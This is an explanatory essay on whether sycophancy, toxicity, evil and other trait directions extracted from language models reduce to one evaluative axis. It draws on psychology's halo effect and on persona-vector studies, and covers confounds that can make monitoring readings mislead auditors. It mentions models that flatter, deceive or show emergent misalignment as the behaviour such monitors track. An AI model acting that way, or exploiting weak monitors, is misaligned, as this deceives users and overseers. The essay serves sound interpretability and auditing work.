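# Do behavioral trait directions in language models reduce to one good-versus-bad axis?

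## What a trait direction is and how several can turn out to be one

A trait direction is a vector (a long list of numbers) that researchers extract from a language model's internal activity and name after a behavioral trait, such as sycophancy (flattering users, or agreeing with them against the facts), toxicity, deception or evil. They use it to monitor the trait while the model answers or trains, and to push the model's behavior toward or away from the trait. Directions for different bad traits often resemble one another, so a reading may respond to more than the trait it is named after. If an auditor sees the sycophancy reading rise during training, the model may have begun to flatter people, but the reading might have risen nearly as much if the model had begun to insult people or give dangerous advice. The auditor would know that the output had got worse but not how, and would therefore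 not know which fix to use, since flattery and abuse need different ones.

### Activations, directions and scores

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and process them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used Llama 2-7B-Chat, where this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Researchers can record the vector's values, called activations, at any layer.

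The simplest way to get a trait direction is to average the model's activations on examples that show the trait and subtract the average on examples that do not. This direction is called the difference of means, and the two groups of examples make up the contrast set. An auditor can then measure how far a new activation lies along the direction, which is its projection score. To compute it, the auditor multiplies the activation and the direction entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the direction's length.

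Cosine similarity compares two directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost exactly at right angles. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, puts their typical cosine at about 0.017 either side of zero in a 7-billion-parameter model, so a cosine of 0.6 between two trait directions needs an explanation.

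In a simplified example, the residual stream has only three numbers, which measure general badness, flattery and abuse. Real activations have no such labels, which is why the question is difficult. Ordinary answers average (1, 1, 1), flattering answers (5, 4, 1) and abusive answers (5, 1, 4). Subtracting the ordinary average from the other two gives a sycophancy direction of (4, 3, 0) and a toxicity direction of (4, 0, 3). Both have length 5, and their cosine is 16/25, or 0.64. Projected onto the sycophancy direction, the average ordinary answer scores 1.4 and the average flattering answer 6.4. The average abusive answer scores 4.6, nearly two thirds of the way from the ordinary score to the flattering one, even though it contains no more flattery than an ordinary answer.

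Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes, has the same problem. Adding half the sycophancy direction to the ordinary answer changes its activation to (3, 2.5, 1) and raises its toxicity score from 1.4 to 3.0, even though the third number stays the same. Ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along a direction. Ablating the sycophancy direction from the abusive answer lowers its toxicity score from 6.4 to about 3.5.

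Adding a direction to a model's activations (steering) can change the model's behavior even where removing that direction (ablation) shows that its ordinary behavior hardly depends on it. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Models moved through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carried them to a reward or a punishment, sometimes after an announcement. The researchers extracted a direction for good versus bad outcomes. Adding it to the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed 3.8 percent of its moves, while other directions of the same size changed at most 1 percent. But removing it at the layer they had chosen barely reduced the difference in behavior between good and bad announcements, from 0.313 to 0.303.

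### The persona-vector recipe

Many trait directions in recent work come from a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, called persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. For each trait, the researchers write two opposed prompts, one that calls for the trait and one that suppresses it, such as evil and harmless. The model generates answers under both. (Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction, for 100 answers per trait.) A second model grades every answer from 0 to 100, once for whether it shows the intended trait and once for whether it is coherent. The researchers discard answers that score too low on either grade. For each remaining answer, they average the residual stream at one layer over all the answer's tokens. They then average over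 the answers to each prompt, and the difference between the two averages is the trait direction.

To steer with the resulting vector, they scale it to a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer, so that steering strengths are roughly comparable across versions of a model. They did this for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released snapshots from its training. Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. The evil and impolite vectors then shifted in parallel during training, and the paper suggests that the two representations "may be intertwined".

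The recipe can easily produce that kind of result. The judge checks that an evil answer is evil and makes sense, but not how else it differs from the harmless answers. The subtraction keeps those other differences too, such as a colder tone or a general air of wrongdoing.

### Agreement within a trait, separation between traits

Psychologists have long worried that questionnaires meant to measure different traits may measure the same one, and interpretability researchers have borrowed two of their terms. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different traits stay distinguishable. A sycophancy direction needs both. Different prompts should produce much the same direction, and an answer's score along it should not change when the answer becomes abusive without becoming more flattering.

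Directions for the same trait can differ depending on how they are extracted. Braun built steering vectors for 36 behaviors from seven prompt formats each. Vectors for the same behavior had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which formats he compared, though on average they steered about equally well. The cosines varied partly because some formats already contained the answer and others stopped just before it, and the model computes different things at those two points. A cosine between two traits therefore means little without the cosine between two versions of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske's 1959 multitrait-multimethod matrix puts both kinds of comparison in one table for this reason.

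Researchers usually offer accuracy as evidence of separation, but accuracy cannot establish it. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) demonstrates this with two scores. The first is 1 when a trait is present and 0 when it is absent. The second is the same, plus 0.5 whenever the answer has some other attribute, such as being bad in any way at all. On the second score, answers with the trait get 1 or 1.5, and answers without it get 0 or 0.5. Both scores rank every answer with the trait above every answer without it, so both are perfectly accurate. However, only the second score changes when badness changes and the trait does not.

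### Three explanations for the overlap

A sycophancy direction and a toxicity direction may point partly the same way because the traits occur together, because the measuring procedure created the resemblance, or because the model uses one representation for both. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same pair.

Some traits do go together. Toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so Braun thinks some entanglement of the two may be inherent. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and failures of truthfulness over 8,830 items. That is moderate (either score accounts for about 16 percent of the variation in the other), and part of it may arise because judges who dislike an answer mark it down on every count. The audit also found that some models refused plainly unethical proposals but still gave in to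 requests for flattery. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.75 between vectors for "calm" and "dependable" and 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and attributes both to stereotypes the model learned from its training text.

If trait directions overlap because the traits occur together, then traits that appear together more often in behavior or text should have more similar directions, and traits that seldom appear together should have well-separated ones. Using a contrast set that varies flattery but holds the answers' other bad qualities fixed should also make the sycophancy direction less similar to the other trait directions.

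The procedure can produce overlapping directions simply because they share a baseline. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination all came from contrasts in which the neutral prompt opened with "You are a helpful assistant." Subtracting the same baseline from three different averages gives the results a shared component, which might be described as "unlike the helpful assistant". *The Assistant Axis* (2026) computes a direction of roughly that kind, the contrast between a model's default assistant persona and the average of many other roles.

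Gangloff shows how large the effect can be, using concepts that have no moral content. He built vectors for 136 mathematical concepts by subtracting the same baseline collection of texts for each, and the average cosine between them was roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The vectors for rings and metric spaces looked nearly parallel. When he instead subtracted the average over all the concepts, which is called centering, the mean cosine fell to zero and the vectors distinguished the concepts better. But centering is a somewhat suspect test, because it removes whatever the vectors have in common, including any component that the model really uses.

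A contrast can also vary two things at once. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, compared instructions to reason as a Kantian or as a utilitarian with a neutral instruction. Each contrast varied both whether the model was asked to use an ethical framework and which one. They wrote the two vectors as *s* + *d* and *s* − *d*, where *s* is the shared part and *d* the specific part, and found that *d* accounted for only 5 to 8 percent of a vector's squared length, compared with 18 percent in the three-number example above. Vectors built the same way for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone shared much less, so the method does not produce the same overlap for every pair.

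Correlated examples cause a similar problem. Klein trained probes for the quality of service in restaurant reviews, using data in which service and food were mostly good or bad together. In one model, scores from equally accurate probes moved 54 to 83 percent of the way from one service rating to the other when only the remarks about food changed. Training on data without the correlation removed most of this sensitivity, though some remained on these reviews, where the food and service directions were well aligned. If the procedure causes an overlap, the overlap should shrink or change when researchers change the baseline, the prompts or the examples, and unrelated neutral concepts put through the same procedure should overlap about as much.

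If several traits shared a representation, the model would compute one quantity that all of those behaviors depend on. The overlap between trait directions should then remain under new baselines and with carefully separated examples. Removing the shared component should disturb many traits, and training that shifts one trait should shift others, as seems to happen in emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces many kinds. Steering one trait should also shift the others, but this is weaker evidence, because a vector that mixes two traits will shift both even if the model represents them separately. Xu and Sun's two vectors shifted the Kantian and utilitarian scores of answers similarly, but plain prompting moved those scores apart, which shows that the model could still separate the two kinds of reasoning.

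Traits can share a representation that isn't about good and bad. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), five vectors named for different traits all mainly made the model act more on its own and defer less. An evaluative axis is a more specific proposal, in which a single direction would encode valence across many subjects. Valence is how good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant, the model represents something as being.

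Sycophancy is hard to place on a single good-versus-bad axis because flattery can be warm and pleasant without being good. In the studies behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), one facet of sycophancy, excitement, was associated with positive perceptions, while another, obsequiousness, was not. A sycophancy direction might therefore lean toward the good end of an axis of pleasantness but toward the bad end of an axis of moral approval. The lean toward pleasantness may be slight. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite answers at seven levels of sycophancy, and politeness and sentiment shifted only modestly while the judged sycophancy rose steeply.

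### Overlap as a matter of degree

Most of these cases can't be classified simply as one direction or several, because the answer can change with the layer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares directions for sycophantic agreement (the model echoes a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5, although it can produce the correct answer) and genuine agreement (the user's claim is correct). The cosine between the two was about 0.99 in early layers, fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose again somewhat from layer 30. A direction for sycophantic praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. An auditor using the same method would therefore measure agreement in general at an early layer, but sycophantic agreement specifically about twenty layers later.

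Directions that share a large component can still differ in useful ways. Setting the first number in each toy direction to zero leaves (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), which do not overlap and which separate flattery from abuse perfectly. But the shared component may also contribute to steering. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that forcing all its personality directions to right angles made steering much weaker, so it separated only the pairs with a cosine above 0.5. An auditor might do best to keep two readings, one for the general component and one for the sycophancy direction with that component removed. The second is worth keeping if it has incremental validity, meaning that it predicts flattery the general reading misses.

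## How much overlap to expect from the way people judge traits

Directions for different traits should overlap somewhat, because many traits are related. Someone who hears that a colleague is cruel will usually guess that the colleague is also selfish and cold, and will often be right. Language models are trained on text by people who make such guesses, so a model with cruelty and coldness at right angles would not reflect part of how people use those words. Two unrelated directions in a large model have a cosine close to zero, but sycophancy and deception can be different traits without meeting that standard. An overlap between two trait directions is surprising only when it exceeds the overlap in human judgment, which psychologists have measured for about a century.

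### Halo effects and the dimensions of human judgment

The psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the halo effect its classic description in 1920. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, defines it as a judge's tendency to let a general attitude toward a person influence ratings of specific abilities. The book gives Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated 0.64 with those of character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. Intelligence and leadership may really go together, but physique has little to do with either, so the judge's overall impression of each cadet probably influenced the ratings. Psychologists distinguish true halo, where the traits actually occur together, from illusory halo, which comes from the rater, but ratings alone seldom show how much each contributes.

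Charles Osgood and colleagues found in the 1950s that a general sense of good and bad also underlies the meanings of words. Their method, the semantic differential, has people rate many things on many scales with opposite adjectives at each end. Factor analysis is then used to find a few underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations between scales. Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt (2013), in *Integrating the stereotype content model (warmth and competence)*, report that Osgood's cross-cultural study used 100 things and about 60 scales. The largest dimension was evaluation, which included good–bad, positive–negative and true–false. Next came potency (strong–weak, heavy–light) and activity (fast–slow, active–passive). Activity was the least stable of the three, and for people and social groups it tended to merge with potency.

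Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan asked in 1968 whether the same held for personality traits. They had students sort more than 60 trait words into piles, with each pile describing one person. Friendly and Glucksberg (1970), in *On the Description of Subcultural Lexicons*, repeated the procedure and described the calculation. They let *d*(*i*, *j*) be the number of students who put traits *i* and *j* in different piles. The distance between the two traits is the sum, over every trait *k*, of (*d*(*i*, *k*) − *d*(*j*, *k*))². Two traits are close on this measure if students separated them from each of the other traits about equally often, even if few students put the two in the same pile. A technique called multidimensional scaling turns the distances into a map.

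Rosenberg's map needed only two dimensions, each running from bad to good. The social dimension ran from traits such as cold and unpopular to traits such as warm and sociable. The intellectual dimension ran from traits such as foolish to traits such as skillful and persistent. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick report in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that the two dimensions were nearly at right angles. Psychologists now usually call them warmth and competence.

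Osgood found one evaluative dimension, while Rosenberg found two. Kervyn and colleagues reconciled the findings by having 73 Americans rate 23 social groups on both sets of dimensions. Evaluation correlated 0.80 with warmth and 0.48 with competence, although warmth and competence correlated only 0.11 with each other. Evaluation therefore runs diagonally across the warmth and competence dimensions, from cold and incompetent to warm and competent.

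A line halfway between two axes at right angles has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of them. A researcher who found a "general goodness" direction in a model with a cosine of 0.71 to two trait directions might therefore conclude that the traits were much the same, even if the trait directions were at right angles. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, made a similar change of coordinates, turning the three largest factors in trait ratings into general evaluation plus two descriptive dimensions. Where the analyst draws the axes thus partly determines whether a set of ratings contains a single good-versus-bad axis, but it doesn't change the number of dimensions the ratings need.

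The number of dimensions can change with the people judging and the words they judge. Friendly and Glucksberg gave Princeton students 40 ordinary trait words and 20 campus slang terms to sort, such as "wonk" and "lunch" (a graceless, socially unattractive student). Two dimensions were enough to fit how 15 freshmen sorted the words, but fitting how 15 seniors sorted them required a third, which was desirability by Princeton's own social standards. A model trained to be a good assistant might conceivably acquire a similar local standard.

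Warmth can also be divided into friendliness and morality. Koch, Smith and colleagues distinguished the two in *Four Facets of Social Evaluation*, which reports five studies with 7,972 participants, and they also separated ability from assertiveness. A single warmth score would describe sycophancy and deception badly, because sycophancy can be friendly without being honest, and deception rates low on morality but could be friendly or hostile.

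### Human associations in the geometry of word meanings

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared Osgood's kind of data with the inside of a model. Their human data came from a survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the United States, who rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. On average 24 people rated each word on each scale. The researchers used 32 scales, having dropped four that nearly duplicated others. (Trustworthy–untrustworthy went because it was too close to true–untrue.)

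For the models, they put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations over tokens and prompts, using layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. To build an axis for a scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or great and terrible, and computed a vector for each word in the same way. They then subtracted the negative word's vector from the positive word's in each pair and averaged the ten differences. This is the difference-of-means method applied to single words instead of a model's answers.

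A word's projection onto an axis agreed fairly well with how people rated the word, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to above 0.8 across the scales. Where two scales correlated strongly in the survey, the model's corresponding axes also tended to have a high cosine similarity.

The researchers then used principal component analysis to measure how much of the variation among the 32 axes fits in a few dimensions. This method finds the direction that accounts for the most variation in a set of vectors, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. If the axes had all been at right angles to each other, any three components would have accounted for 9.4 percent of the variance (3/32). The first three accounted for more than 45 percent in the 3B model and more than 33 percent in the 70B model. The first component was close to good–bad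 in both the survey and the models. The second and third components of the survey did not match those of the models individually, but the three-dimensional spaces formed by the first three components lined up closely.

These shares are far larger than 32 independent axes would produce, but too small for the axes to all be the same. More than half of the variance in the small model, and up to two thirds in the large one, lies outside the first three components. Some of that variance is presumably noise, since ten word pairs define an axis only roughly.

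Kozlowski and Boutyline also tested whether the overlap affects a model's answers. For every word and scale, they asked the model whether it associated the word, say "piano", more with one end of the scale or the other, say "beautiful" or "ugly", and recorded the probabilities of the two answers. They then steered along one scale's axis and measured the answers on the other 31 scales. They added the axis only at the tokens of the word being rated, scaled to about a third of the activation's length. They didn't steer at the position where the model produces its answer, so any effect had to pass through its representation of the word.

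Steering along one axis also affected other scales, in proportion to the cosine between the axes. If the beautiful–ugly axis points partly in the same direction as soft–hard, steering a piano toward beautiful also makes the model more likely to call it soft. This spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, but the effect on the target scale was also smaller, by a factor of about ten. The researchers attribute the smaller spillover to the large model being harder to steer, rather than to less overlap between its features. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

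*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) had earlier found the same pattern before the first layer, in the table where a model looks up a starting vector for each token. The study used 301 of the words and 28 scales. In Gemma 3 12B, the cosines between axes correlated 0.76 with the human correlations between scales, but the cosines were much smaller in size. Many were between 0.1 and 0.3, and others were below 0.05, while the human correlations were often high.

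The 2025 study also tried whitening, which rescales a space so that its variation is equal in all directions. Other researchers had used whitening to reduce side effects of steering. In the 2025 study, it lowered the average correlation between the model's projections and human ratings by about 20 percent. So at least some of the overlap between axes is meaningful, and a method that reduces that overlap can make each direction a worse measure of its own concept.

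This evidence all concerns how a model judges words, which may not match how it behaves. A model that associates softness with kindness when it describes a piano may not act more kindly when its own manner becomes softer.

### Two evaluative axes for personality

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, studied something closer to trait directions by having a model act out the traits. Their human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers gave 77 million ratings of fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. They averaged the ratings for each of 2,000 characters on each scale. The correlation between two scales across these characters measures how much people think the two traits go together.

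They adapted the persona-vector recipe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, contrasting the two poles of each scale. They also cast the model as a character, for example Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". As each character, the model generated three responses describing what it would do in each of ten everyday scenarios, which another model had written to separate the poles. With five characters, this made 150 responses per pole. The rest followed the usual recipe, at layer 20, and gave directions for 385 scales.

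Subtracting one pole of a trait from its opposite removes whatever the two have in common, such as the general effect of playing a character. The shared baseline that made Gangloff's mathematical concepts look nearly parallel can therefore have little effect here. When Geng and colleagues subtracted the average of all 385 directions, their main result hardly changed.

That result comes from comparing two tables, one of correlations between human ratings and one of correlations between the model's directions, over all 73,920 pairs of scales. The tables correlate at 0.77. Synonyms would produce some agreement in any competent model, so the researchers removed pairs of scales within clusters that people treat as nearly interchangeable, and the correlation was still 0.71. The scales that matched worst included Coke–Pepsi and Greek–Roman, where the human ratings weren't very informative either.

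This design may inflate the agreement, because Geng and colleagues chose the characters from the same human ratings. If the most cunning characters are also cold, the directions for cunning and coldness will both partly reflect characters like Baelish, whether or not the model otherwise associates the two traits. Prompts that named only the trait avoid this problem. On the 220 scales where all the prompting methods worked, they gave a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.78 for prompts with characters, so most of the agreement remains. Some of the drop may have a different cause, since characters may also have made the model's acting clearer. But the trait-only prompts worked least well for the traits an auditor cares about most. Of 54 morally loaded scales, 18 yielded too few usable responses at the harmful end, because the model tended to refuse to act that way.

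Principal component analysis of the 385 directions produced two large components. The first explained 37 percent of the variance and was intellectual (knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy, factual–exaggerating). The second explained 22 percent and combined warmth and valence, in scales such as warm–cold, cruel–kind and positive–negative. No other component reached 10 percent. The two large components are close to Rosenberg's two axes, and the procedure gave the model no information about which traits belonged together.

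The result favors at least two evaluative axes because both components have a better end and a worse end. If the model had only one evaluative axis for character, kindness and knowledge should both load mainly on it. The evidence for a second axis is the size of the second component and the way good and bad traits divide between the two components by subject. The right angle between the components is not evidence, since principal component analysis always produces right angles. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, as Kervyn's results suggest, would give one axis of general goodness and another running from kind but foolish to cold but expert. Describing the traits would still require both. Removing the first component from every direction left the match with human ratings at 0.61, so the human pattern does not depend on that component alone.

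The order of the components means less, because a quiz with more questions about kindness and fewer about cleverness would probably have put warmth first. The traits also vary in more than two ways, since it takes 21 components to explain 90 percent of the variance. Kozlowski and Boutyline's single evaluative component is also compatible with this, because they studied words for all kinds of things, as Osgood did, while Geng and colleagues studied personalities, as Rosenberg did.

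Geng and colleagues also tried their directions on dialogue, using quoted lines from 256 characters whom the model had not played. The resulting profiles agreed modestly with human ratings, with a median correlation of 0.33 across all scales. In one of the failures, Little John's blunt lines scored as cold and self-interested, though raters see him as a warm companion. The directions had picked up how he talks, so an auditor should expect them to misjudge a curt but considerate answer in the same way.

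All of this evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model playing roles, and the traits of a model's usual assistant persona may be organized differently. Geng and colleagues did not steer with the directions or remove them, so the match in geometry does not show that two evaluative axes affect the model's behavior. Kozlowski and Boutyline did intervene, but they tested the effect on judgments about words.

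### Human correlations as a benchmark

These results suggest comparing the overlap between two trait directions with the correlation between the same two traits in human ratings, and treating any excess as suspect. The excess could come from the measuring procedure or from a representation that the model shares between the traits and people do not. The quiz data that Geng and colleagues used are public, and Greenberg and Over's *PersonalityMap* describes a tool for looking up the correlation between almost any pair of human traits.

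The two numbers are not on the same scale, however. Suppose *u* and *v* are two trait directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they spread. The correlation between projection scores on *u* and *v* is

*u*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*u*ᵀΣ*u* · *v*ᵀΣ*v*).

The correlation between projection scores on two trait directions equals the cosine between those directions if the activations spread equally in every direction, which they generally do not. An auditor can avoid this problem by having the model read the same items that people rated and correlating the projection scores directly, or can keep the cosines and calibrate them on a set of reference traits.

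This example of the second method uses invented numbers. An auditor builds directions for 50 ordinary traits using the same procedure and plots each pair's cosine against its human correlation. The points follow a line through the origin with a slope of 0.4, and most fall within 0.1 of it. The auditor therefore expects a new pair's cosine to be 0.4 times its human correlation. The auditor then checks two pairs, with every direction pointing toward the trait it is named after.

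| Pair | Human correlation | Expected cosine | Measured cosine | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude and cruel | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Flattering and abusive | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Rude and cruel look like a more troubling pair than flattering and abusive if the expected overlap is zero. Judged against the human benchmark, rude and cruel overlap about as much as expected, while flattering and abusive overlap far more than they should. The cosine between flattering and abusive is only 0.28, but people see almost no connection between those traits, so the auditor should look for whatever else the two contrast sets have in common. The human figures also need to be calibrated using the reference traits. Without that calibration, a cosine of 0.60 between rude and cruel would seem safely below the human figure of 0.75, even though it would be twice what the reference traits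 predict.

The auditor also has to choose between human ratings of individuals and of social groups, and ratings of individuals are the better match for a model's persona. Fiske and colleagues report that warmth and competence tend to correlate positively, though modestly, when people judge individuals, but often negatively when they judge social groups. Americans, for instance, tended to see rich people as competent and cold.

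Even the right ratings contain a halo effect, and collecting more of them does not remove it. When Geng and colleagues split their raters at random into two halves, the two tables of trait correlations agreed almost perfectly, at 0.998. This means the correlations contain little random noise, but a bias that most raters share will appear in both halves. Fictional characters may strengthen that bias, since writers often create heroes to be loved and villains to be hated.

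The human benchmark is therefore probably too lenient. If it came from Thorndike's judge, a model whose scores for intelligence and physique correlated at 0.51 would pass, but an auditor would still be wrong to treat the intelligence score as a measure of intelligence. A model can learn the halo effect from people's writing, along with their knowledge of which traits really go together. Overlap above the human level is a reason to distrust a direction, but matching that level isn't enough to trust it. The auditor also needs to know how often the behaviors occur together, preferably from measures that a general impression is unlikely to influence, such as whether the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects.

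## Measuring the overlap between trait directions and ruling out artifacts

An auditor has to measure the overlap between two trait directions before comparing it with human judgment. The first step is to extract every direction from the same layer and token positions. A cosine between directions from different layers would mean little, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the same two behaviors can overlap almost completely at one layer and hardly at all at another. The auditor then computes the cosine for every pair of directions, correlates their projection scores on a common set of answers, and runs principal component analysis to see how many dimensions it takes to describe the directions. Repeating these steps with random directions and with shuffled labels shows how large the numbers get when no trait is involved.

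### Why cosines and score correlations can disagree

Unlike a cosine, a correlation between projection scores depends on the text being scored. In the toy directions (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3), the entries stand for general badness, flattery and abuse. Suppose these three vary independently across the answers that the auditor scores. If they all vary equally, the correlation equals the cosine, 0.64. If badness has twice the standard deviation of the other two, the correlation rises to 0.88. If badness is the same in every answer, the correlation falls to zero.

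The cosine is the better guide to steering because it measures how much of one direction the auditor adds when steering along another. The correlation is the better guide to monitoring, provided that the answers used to compute it resemble the ones the auditor will monitor. It should be an ordinary correlation, which subtracts each list's average, rather than a cosine between the two lists of scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found, on the related task of matching neurons to concepts, that adding 1 to every activation made cosine almost useless but left the other measures unchanged.

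Cosines and score correlations also need different baselines. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions will have a cosine near zero. But if a set of answers varies almost entirely along eight of those dimensions, only the parts of the directions that lie within those eight affect the scores, and the scores will typically correlate at about 0.35 (1/√8), positively or negatively. A score correlation of 0.35 between sycophancy and toxicity would then be unremarkable, although a cosine of 0.35 would be far outside the range for random directions.

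Two directions with a low cosine can still have similar effects on behavior. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares several ways of building a vector for the same purpose. In all three models tested, vectors found by optimization had cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value with difference-of-means vectors, yet both kinds affected behavior comparably.

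### What a cosine implies about the shared part

Suppose each trait direction consists of a part that all the traits share, with length *g*, and a part of its own, with length *s*, and that all these parts are at right angles. The product of two directions then contains only the shared part, so

cosine = *g*² / (*g*² + *s*²).

In this model, the cosine is the fraction of each direction's squared length that is shared. It is 0.5 if the shared and trait-specific parts are equally long, 0.8 if the shared part is twice as long, and 0.2 if the shared part is half as long. Even a cosine of 0.5 means that half of each direction's squared length is not specific to its trait.

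Principal component analysis helps test whether the shared part is the same across traits. A single pair of directions isn't enough, because sycophancy and deception might overlap in tone while deception and toxicity overlap in something else. If ten directions, all scaled to length one, have a cosine of 0.5 between every pair because of a single shared part, the first component accounts for 55 percent of the variance and the other nine for 5 percent each. If the traits instead form two unrelated groups of five, with cosines of 0.5 inside each group, two components account for 30 percent each.

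Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average direction, but these figures assume that the auditor has not done so. This centering removes any component that ten bad traits share with the same sign, so the analysis would then show nine equal dimensions and no common axis. The problem goes away if the list contains as many good traits as bad ones, because the shared component then has opposite signs in the two halves and cancels out of the average. An auditor who has only bad traits should skip the subtraction.

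### Overlap from a shared baseline

The same algebra can give two directions a cosine of 0.5 with no valence involved. Let *a* and *b* be the average activations for two traits and *n* the average for the neutral examples, all measured from a common center. The two directions are *a* − *n* and *b* − *n*. If the three averages vary independently and equally in a space with thousands of dimensions, they have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles. The dot product of the two directions is then about |*n*|², and each direction has a squared length of about 2|*n*|², so the cosine is about 0.5.

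If the neutral average sits twice as far from the center as the other two, the cosine rises to 0.8. Gangloff found average cosines of 0.7 to 0.8 for mathematical concepts, which correspond to a shared part 1.5 to 2 times as long as the specific part.

Researchers can easily mistake this component for a finding. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) measures three modes of sycophancy from one baseline and reports that all three push the activations the same way, and that this common shift accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in the deviations. The paper interprets the shift as the model entering a sycophantic mode, which may be right, but three unrelated behaviors measured from a shared baseline could also have a common shift that explains about as much of the variance.

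Drawing fresh neutral examples for each trait removes only the overlap caused by chance differences between samples. If all the neutral examples are calm, short and helpful, every trait direction will still include the opposite of those qualities. A better check is to use a different kind of neutral text and see whether the cosines between trait directions change.

### Overlap from style, refusals and length

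Prompts that ask a model to be evil or to make things up also ask it to play a role, and it may write more theatrically in both cases. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports signs of this. A crosscoder learns a dictionary of features from the activations of two models at once. Each feature is a direction that responds to a recognizable kind of text. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder with 131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They built persona vectors for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behavior in the Llama model and listed the ten features closest to each vector.

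A feature for elaborate dramatic prose with introspective monologues was on the lists for evil (cosine 0.267) and hallucinating (0.201) but not sycophantic. The researchers suggest it may be a general role-playing feature. If the evil and hallucinating vectors overlapped only through this feature, their cosine would be about 0.05, the product of its cosines with each. It would take many such features to produce a cosine of 0.5.

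Other candidates among the features closest to the hallucinating vector included formal writing, corporate or legal language, numbered lists and colons used as separators. The sycophantic vector's list included assistant greetings, marketing copy and acceptance of role-play requests. Several features on the evil vector's list concerned harmful content, but none on the other two lists did. This is only weak evidence against a common badness component, because a broad good-versus-bad direction might not appear as a single feature in this kind of dictionary.

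Refusals under the trait-suppressing prompt can make trait directions overlap. If the questions for several harmful traits invite harmful answers, the model may refuse under that prompt, and a judge that scores only the trait will count the refusal as a perfect example of the trait's absence. Each direction will then contain a component for complying instead of refusing, and the traits will look related. The grading instructions in *The Assistant Axis* give refusals their own label instead of a score, so researchers can count and exclude them.

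A direction meant to capture a trait can mostly capture text length instead. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) extracted sentiment directions from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They also built a length direction by contrasting pairs above and below the median word count. At one layer of AfroLlama, the Yoruba sentiment direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with the length direction, even though sentiment directions from separate sets of topics agreed with each other at 0.943. The researchers therefore rejected any layer where the absolute cosine between sentiment and length reached 0.15.

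An auditor can do the same for other possible confounds by building directions for theatrical style, refusal and coldness of tone, then reporting each trait direction's cosine with them. Gangloff used another control, which needs no language model: he represented each text by statistics of its words and word pairs and repeated his whole analysis on those. The word statistics matched or outperformed the concept vectors at capturing how closely his mathematical concepts were related. Once he removed what the word statistics explained, none of that structure remained in the vectors. If word statistics reproduce the overlap between two trait directions, shared vocabulary may be enough to explain it.

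### Comparing with random and shuffled directions

The simplest baseline is a set of random directions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses this kind of baseline to decide which of eleven concept directions, including sycophancy, align with what reward models have learned. The baseline is easy to exceed because random directions have cosines close to zero. Exceeding it shows only that two directions are related in some way, and two directions that both reflect answer length would easily do so.

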